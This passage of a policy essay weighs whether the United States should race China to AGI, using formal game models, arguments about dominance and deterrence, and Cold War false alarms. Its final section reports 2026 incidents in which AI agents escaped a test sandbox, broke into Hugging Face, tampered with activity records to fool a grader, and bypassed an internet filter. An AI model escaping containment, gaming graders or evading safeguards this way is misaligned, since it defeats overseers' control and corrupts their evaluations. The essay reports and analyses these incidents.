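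This is about an eighth of one percent of the nuclear capacity China plans to have by 2030, so national electricity figures wouldn't reveal it. Satellite images might show the substation and cooling equipment, but these would look like a commercial data centre's. People may be harder to hide, because few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and their colleagues would notice if dozens of them left Moonshot or Alibaba and stopped publishing. Limits on researchers' foreign travel would be a weaker sign, since a government might impose them in any strategic industry to prevent leaks and poaching.

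A project large enough to overtake the United States would leave much clearer traces. If America has 16 times as much AI compute as China, even a project that took every AI chip in China would have only a sixteenth of the American total. Such a project would leave Chinese companies with no chips, but they kept releasing strong models throughout 2026.

The absence of traces is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project but almost no evidence against a modest secret laboratory, because a large project is harder to hide. As an illustration, suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent belief in a secret project, which is odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that there would be no traces without a project. If a very large project would escape public notice one time in five, the absence of traces lowers the odds to 0.2 to 9, or about 2 percent. If a small project would escape notice nine times in ten,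 the odds fall only to 0.9 to 9, or about 9 percent.

China's Central Science and Technology Commission could also run such a project. Xi set it up in 2023 to coordinate the drive for technological self-reliance and put Ding Xuexiang in charge. HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* notes that the commission's budgets and plans are not public. A secret project based on robots or brain research, as Zhu might prefer, could also do without huge clusters, though no laboratory has shown that either approach leads to AGI.

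Foreign officials described the spy agency's chip campaign to reporters in some detail. They said it helped companies and did not mention a state AGI laboratory. The Review Commission that recommended an American Manhattan Project offered no evidence of a Chinese one either. Intelligence agencies may know more than they disclose, but American officials who want to race would have a strong reason to make any proof public.

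### Beijing's response to the slowdown debate

Two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. He wanted all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI. The Chinese analysts Qi interviewed were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

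Beijing didn't offer to slow down too, but Amodei hadn't proposed equal terms. He combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China and action against distillation, so even a Chinese government that didn't want to race would have had reason to object. Beijing's response is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a limit that bound both countries equally.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it a dialogue on AI in *Urgent* (2026), while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S.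 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the American name isn't evidence that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences.

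Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the more general Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It isn't clear whether the Shenzhen talks counted as the November round or whether officials also met separately.

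So far the dialogue has produced a forum, a planned warning channel and a spoken understanding about weapons. None of these would slow either country's laboratories, and a government that was racing could have agreed to all of them. The American government, which openly says it is in a race, agreed to them too.

### Could race talk create the race?

Each government has used the other's plans to justify its own. In 2017 China's State Council justified its AI plan partly by saying that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy. American defence and technology circles then treated the plan as proof that the two countries were competing over AI.

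China's chip campaign is a clearer case of one side provoking the other. Xi created the Central Science and Technology Commission not long after the export controls of October 2022, and the spy agency's team calls its task "counter-blockade" work. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, so the controls strengthened an existing drive for self-reliance. The controls may have made China want to race more, but they also reduced its ability to do so, and evidence about motives can't show which effect was larger.

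Race talk, unlike chip controls, does nothing to hold China back, and it can weaken the people in China who want to be careful. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening claim of a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for those in China who argue for safety guardrails.

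There is no proof yet that American talk has turned Chinese policy towards AGI. The first mention of AGI in a five-year plan came after the Review Commission's call for a Manhattan Project, but also after DeepSeek's success and a year of rapid progress in AI, either of which could explain it. The risk lies mainly in decisions Beijing hasn't yet made, such as whether to build the very large clusters it is now studying. Chinese officials who want to build them could cite an American Manhattan Project for AGI as their strongest argument, even if the Americans had started it in the mistaken belief that China had one.

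## Formal models and strategic arguments for and against racing

Competitors can run a high risk of catastrophe even if they all want to avoid it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how with a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions.

### A model of cutting corners

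The model has n teams, each with a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Another parameter, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, cutting corners gains a team little because the most capable team usually wins, but when μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

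Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The reasoning is simplest when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level s. The second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gives up if

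s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to undercut it, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80 percent risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They thought the last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

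| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team gains only a small average chance of winning from each cut in safety, whereas a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety. The last row shows that full information isn't always the most dangerous case. The model is not a good argument for secrecy, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

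A leader acts on what it believes about its rival. The model implies that if American laboratories believed Jensen Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind", they would take fewer precautions than if they believed it was six to nine months behind.

Several assumptions produce these results. The winner takes everything and the losers never catch up, so a small lead is worth a large risk. Every team knows exactly how much danger its choices create, and nobody can make a binding agreement. Luck determines capability, so no team can invest more or hold a rival back. If the model allowed for chip controls, they would widen Δ and let the leader be more careful. The model therefore shows why a narrow lead is dangerous when precautions take time, but not that trying to stay ahead is a mistake. It also can't be used to estimate the real risk, because nobody knows how to measure e or μ.

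There is some evidence that the basic mechanism is real. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change but doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

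### Deciding whether to race

The teams in this model have already decided to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the decision itself as a game between two countries. They score each outcome for one country and intend only the order of the scores to matter:

| Outcome | As proponents of racing see it | With the risks of racing added | With doubts about dominance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
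| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of scores describes a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a mutual race because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone because the winner may not gain dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

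That is only just true, because in the last column racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A country unsure about its rival should still race. This result changes only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing while the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety techniques. If those benefits raised the score for mutual restraint to 4, and the scores were exact amounts, a country would do better to hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Inspections that let each side check on the other would then matter a great deal.

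They also mention that human extinction may be far worse than domination by a rival. If so, a mutual race should score below 0, and if a rival were certain to race, the best response would be to let it win.

### An illustrative calculation

The choice between racing and pacing (limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without stopping) depends on the size of the dangers as well as their order. Let a world in which the United States gets to AGI first be worth 1, a world in which China does be worth v, and a catastrophe be worth 0. If q is the chance that the United States is first and r is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value is

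(1 − r) × (q + (1 − q) × v).

Suppose, for illustration only, that racing gives the United States a 90 percent chance of being first and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while pacing gives it a 70 percent chance of being first and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Value of a Chinese win (v) | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736 | 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.760 | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
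| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846 |

The two policies tie when v is about 0.47. People who agree about every probability can therefore still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how bad a Chinese win would be. But the tie moves a long way when the probabilities change:

| Change to the example | Pacing is better if v is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Pacing lowers the US chance of being first only to 85 percent | Better even at 0 |
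| Racing carries a 12 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20 | 0.89 |
| The risk is 30 percent whenever China is first, under either policy | 0.64 |

The second row matters most for the China-race argument. If pacing shortens the lead only slightly, it is the better choice even for someone who thinks a Chinese win would be as bad as a catastrophe. The last row supports the case for racing, whose proponents say Chinese laboratories are less careful.

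A person can also set v below 0. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials with this attitude might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

The value of v depends on the second premise of the argument as well as the fourth. Let d be the chance that whoever is first gains lasting dominance, and w the value of a world that China permanently dominates. If the order of arrival hardly matters without dominance, then

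v = 1 − d × (1 − w).

Someone who sets w at 0.2 and accepts the original probabilities should favour racing only if d is above about 66 percent. Thinking that Chinese dominance would be terrible and that AGI might bring it isn't enough to justify racing.

*Triple Risk*, which Matthew Rendall wrote with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, names three dangers of racing. The United States could lose the race, which limits q. The race could also start a war, or people could lose control of AI, and both of these add to r. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating. One reason *Triple Risk* cites from it is that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, which would make an American win worth less than 1.

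Proponents of racing can reply that most of these dangers exist anyway if China races, so American restraint would remove little of the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain to race and American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. If they are right, the calculation makes racing look better than it is, because it assumes that China would act the same way whether or not the United States raced.

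### Would the winner dominate?

The case for a high value of d rests on the claim that self-improving AI would turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the size of the lead matters more than having the best model. An AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Unless progress speeds up enormously, a country that is seven months behind will probably be only a level or two behind. If progress does speed up that much, the leader is also more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country dominates.

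Dominance would also require weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and even a brilliant design still has to be manufactured.

James Fearon, a political scientist, goes further in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AGI, or even superintelligence, is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. He says nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them to destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and more tanks, more growth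 or better drones wouldn't change that.

To cancel this protection, a country would need either a strike that destroys all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them or a nearly perfect defence. In a strike, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The enemy can also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even against a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle small bombs into the other side's cities. Russia's concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

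Fearon thinks only something like effective mind control would overturn this reasoning, and he considers the idea fanciful. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that would remain no matter who built AGI first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to support racing, because if nobody can predict what superintelligence could do, nobody can be confident that its owner could use it to dominate others.

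A second, more troubling reply in the same paper is that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Fearon accepts part of this, since he expects countries to build more weapons and change how they deploy them if AGI makes their deterrents look weaker. He also concedes that AGI could help an attacker in a limited war, for example by improving Chinese targeting of American forces during an attack on Taiwan. His argument therefore allows for a real military advantage but gives good reasons to think it would fall well short of lasting dominance over a nuclear power. If AGI can't cancel either country's deterrent, a Chinese lead is less frightening and an American lead wouldn't end the contest.

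### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the risk of losing control of AI is a reason to go faster. A country with a comfortable lead, he writes, can "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and use the time to make its AI safe. He expects that country then to negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports the first part of this plan, because a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. In the model, though, a lead gained through chip controls has the same effect as one gained by going faster.

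Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on American leaders choosing to use their lead this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A country that has justified years of racing by saying that every month counts may find it hard to give up several months. The plan also requires China to wait without attacking and then accept rules it did not write.

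Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point using the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple model of safety. In this model, development is safe as long as the developer's most capable AI stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the AI is to it. But a test is of little use if the developer can't stop when the AI gets too close. Racing makes it harder to stop, so it makes much of the safety work less valuable.

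Safety research benefits from more capable models, as proponents of racing say, but it doesn't follow that faster progress is safer. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Competition also gives companies a reason to put their staff and their AI on capabilities work rather than safety. And better models can't shorten the time needed for some of the protections people need, such as laws and an agreement with China.

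Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. *Triple Risk* cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 40 percent gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey didn't cover whether such AI would succeed, and it didn't compare a fast path with a slow one. There is better evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get a reward, including the investigations of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. This evidence makes it hard to defend a value of r close to 0, but it doesn't show whether hurrying adds two percentage points or twenty to the risk.

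### Getting through the uncertain period faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed in her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have built. A government that doesn't know tends to assume the worst and arm itself, which alarms the other side. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster development would shorten the uncertainty, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

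Her argument offers less support for the China race than her conclusion suggests. She assumes that governments will be open enough to follow each other's test results and the scale of their training runs, and she rejects the idea that AGI would be a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so she has a much longer uncertain period in mind than most proponents of the race do.

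Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Stable nuclear deterrence took years of diplomacy and new strategic ideas, while the balance in AI could change within weeks. He especially worries about a "flash war", in which the two sides' automated systems react to each other and escalate before anyone can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

The collection's editors say that the choice between these views depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. The events of 2026 support Brundage on this point, since American laboratories kept their strongest models internal while the competition grew. *Racing to the Precipice* complicates Kreps's view, because in its model better knowledge of a rival makes accidents more likely. Both could be right, because she is concerned with wars that start from miscalculation, while the model describes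 developers who cut corners. A government that published its progress might make such wars less likely but accidents more likely.

### Preventive attack and sabotage

A country that expects its rival to gain lasting dominance from AGI has a reason to attack first, so racing becomes more dangerous the more firmly leaders believe that the winner will gain such dominance.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this danger to prevent a race. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each major power would be ready to disable any project that aimed at superintelligence. A power would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every government would expect its own project to fail, none would try to rush ahead.

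Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see three main weaknesses:

- AI may make data centres and their software much harder to sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile attack on a nuclear power.
- The threat works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence would be disastrous or decisive, and that the other side would really attack.
- Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train dangerous models without a large data centre that an enemy can find, so the arrangement would be temporary.

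They don't reject deterrence altogether, because it could gain time for safety research and diplomacy. A race also raises the risk of nuclear escalation, so they can't say whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

Countries may also be less willing to attack than the theory implies. *Triple Risk* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China may have little interest in stopping American progress. It could let the Americans do the hardest work, obtain the results through espionage and put them to better use, while an attack would destroy the work it hoped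 to copy.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three groups: protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival. Protection is expensive because a rival can target laboratories, power lines, software or people. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance could include openness or sharing technology, both of which conflict with a policy of getting AGI first and keeping it. He adds that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they expect AGI to do, even if they are wrong. A government that says it is racing for "global dominance" could therefore give its rival a reason to plan sabotage long before any laboratory is close to AGI.

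## Earlier claims that a rival was ahead

In the 1940s and again in the late 1950s, Americans hurried to build a new weapon because they believed a dictatorship was ahead of them, but both times the rival was far behind. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Belfield retells the two episodes as a warning to people who work on AI. He feared that well-meaning experts would one day back a sprint to AGI because they wrongly believed China had started one. Two years later, a US commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI without showing that China had one. Belfield and Christian Ruhl made a similar case to policymakers in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

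### The German bomb

German scientists were the first to split uranium atoms, and the physicist Leo Szilárd feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that he drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German research. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year.

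In June 1942, Germany decided against an atomic bomb program on the scale of the American one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The forecast was reasonable, since the much richer United States tested its first bomb three years later.

The Allies didn't know about this decision at the time. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme. That November the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the advancing armies to search for German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg that also suggested this. In April 1945 the team found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

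Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the project. Officials threatened him with deportation to keep him from telling the others why he left. The work continued partly because the United States was still at war with Japan, which gave the bomb a second purpose. Belfield also thinks that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it, because people have invested so much in it. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilárd, which reminded President Truman that the bomb was meant as a defence against Germany and asked him not to use it unless Japan refused to surrender. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

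A reader of Belfield's post objected that a Nazi bomb would have been so terrible that the project was worth starting even if nobody knew whether Germany had one. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start it, given what they knew, but he complains that nobody found out sooner and that so little changed once they did.

Belfield estimates that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though nobody can check this. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets and which tested a bomb in 1949. The American monopoly lasted four years and did not lead to lasting dominance. This is some evidence against the second premise of the China-race argument, although advanced AI, unlike a bomb, might help design its successors.

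### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap". With enough ICBMs, the Soviets could destroy American bombers on the ground and so prevent most of a retaliatory strike.

The State Department has since published many of the secret estimates. In the August 1958 estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had "selected arbitrarily" these two numbers to give some measure of Soviet capacity. They admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missiles.

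In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production of intercontinental missiles had begun. A CIA paper accepted this as fact in June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified internal CIA history. In August an expert panel noticed that the Soviets had made only 15 test flights since November, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected. Most agencies then stopped believing that the Soviets had a crash programme, but they still expected them to have a large missile force soon.

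The table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers they expected, or believed they had found, in mid-1961. CIA analysts later worked out that the true number was four.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 50 | 10 to 25 |

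The first row comes from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and the second from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Belfield repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, that a 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles. The declassified versions don't support this. The September estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), was at least two and a half times the actual number, but it was low enough to end the fear of a missile gap.

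The main mistake was to infer from continued testing that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely. The rocket was powerful but impractical as a weapon, partly because its fuel couldn't be left in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

American analysts filled gaps in their evidence with assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that in August 1960 they could not positively identify a single operational launch site. The CIA still projected 400 launchers for mid-1963, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700. The Air Force believed that the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority and would build whatever that required. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, estimated Soviet ICBMs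 more accurately.

There was already evidence against a large Soviet missile force. The CIA compared the Soviet programme with American ones and calculated that 500 operational missiles would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. The head of Army intelligence argued that ignoring this negative evidence led to overestimates. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the sites, which was possible because spy planes had not photographed much of the Soviet Union.

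Satellites settled the dispute. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) explains that American intelligence had to prove a negative, which only photographs of every likely launch area could do. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. By September 1961 the agencies had better photographs, data from missile tests and the testimony of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. They now projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, while the Air Force still projected about 250. The actual number was 91.

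The new evidence made some Soviet threats look smaller, but it confirmed the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

### Who gained, and what the United States built

The Air Force gave the highest estimates and stood to gain most from them, because a large Soviet force was a reason to buy more American bombers and missiles. The claim of a gap also helped politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy used it against the Republicans, and Belfield writes that it is still unclear whether he believed it. The Army and Navy gave lower estimates, which also served their interests because they competed with the Air Force for the same defence budget. Their estimates were closest to the truth, so an estimate that served an agency's interests was not necessarily wrong.

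After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By Ellsberg's account, it deployed its first ICBMs in 1959 and had about 40 by 1961. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

Belfield thinks the false alarm brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. It probably made the American programme faster and larger, but it can't have started the programme, because his timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success.

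The build-up continued after the gap disappeared. The head of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Gresham, and the United States eventually built about 1,000. Miller and Arbatov, in *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, quote a 1967 speech in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, described a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons. He said that if a weapon works, people in many places press the government to buy it.

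The Soviet Union eventually built the large missile force that Americans had feared. In March 1963 US intelligence saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to match American numbers, but thought they were far from willing to accept inferiority (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22*, 1963). By October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers. The American build-up may have been one cause, but these estimates can't show how large a force the Soviets would have built without it.

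### Hidden programmes that were real

Americans have also underestimated the Soviet Union. They had expected it to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Much of the speed came from designs stolen by spies, and the Americans didn't know how much the spies had taken.

Western intelligence failed for longer, and more seriously, over the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest programme in history to develop them. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is the best historical support for people who doubt that China would keep an AI treaty.

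The Soviet biological weapons programme, however, was another mistaken race. The Soviets assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty, but President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969. His decision also shows that a government can close a weapons programme despite the "mad momentum" McNamara described. The United States did not need its own biological weapons to stay secure from the Soviet ones, so a rival's secret programme, even when it is real, isn't always a good reason to build the same weapons.

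### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases can't show how often claims that a rival is ahead turn out to be false. Belfield chose his two main examples because the claim was mistaken in both, and when a reader pointed this out, he agreed that they didn't prove a general pattern. He suggests that governments judged their rivals correctly in some races, perhaps including the battleship race of the early 1900s. He meant his two examples to give people a memorable reason to check whether they are really in a race.

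AI also differs from these weapons in that private companies build most frontier models and need customers, which makes some claims easier for outsiders to check. Khrushchev could exaggerate his missile force for years because no American could inspect it, but outsiders can run public benchmarks on a new Chinese model within days of its release. This is roughly how testers corrected the claims that Kimi K3 had closed the gap with the United States. They can't test a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, or one built by a secret Chinese project of the kind American officials have alleged.

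Private ownership may also make an AI race harder to stop. A government could cancel a missile it no longer needed, but an AI company would still have customers and investors even if Washington decided that China wasn't racing.

Analysts can count chips roughly as they once counted Soviet missile launchers. But they recognised Soviet launch sites partly because the sites resembled those at the test range, whereas a secret AI data centre could pass for a commercial one. Belfield and Ruhl warn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert who argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match them.

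Software can also be copied. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. A country that stole a finished AI model would need only the chips to run it, so an accurate estimate of how far behind it was could be out of date the next day.

Defenders of racing have one good reason to resist the comparison. US analysts calculated that a strike to disarm the American bomber force would take 400 to 500 Soviet missiles on launchers, which would have taken years to build, so four missiles were no threat to it. With AI, a rival might need only one hidden project that was slightly ahead, and missing it could do far more harm than a false alarm. This holds only if AI causes runaway progress by speeding up its own development, which is disputed.

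Even then, it would make sense to spend heavily to find out what the rival is doing. Belfield suggests tracking researchers, compute and government spending, but this helps only if people treat a lack of traces as evidence. By 1960 American analysts had searched for a large Soviet missile force and found almost no sign of one, yet most still predicted hundreds of missiles.

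## What a US slowdown would do to the lead over China

Evidence on whether a US slowdown would give China the lead was scarce until 2026, when leading American laboratories paused parts of their work after safety failures.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, its internal benchmark of how well AI exploits software flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. The model's agents (copies working at the same time) escaped from their isolated environment, coordinated through a shared message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the answers. They also tampered with the records of their activity to trick the automated grader. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* both describe the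 incident. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

OpenAI then paused its training in stages. In August it stopped product-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and promised to pause all other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. The interruption can't have lasted long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later in the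 autumn.

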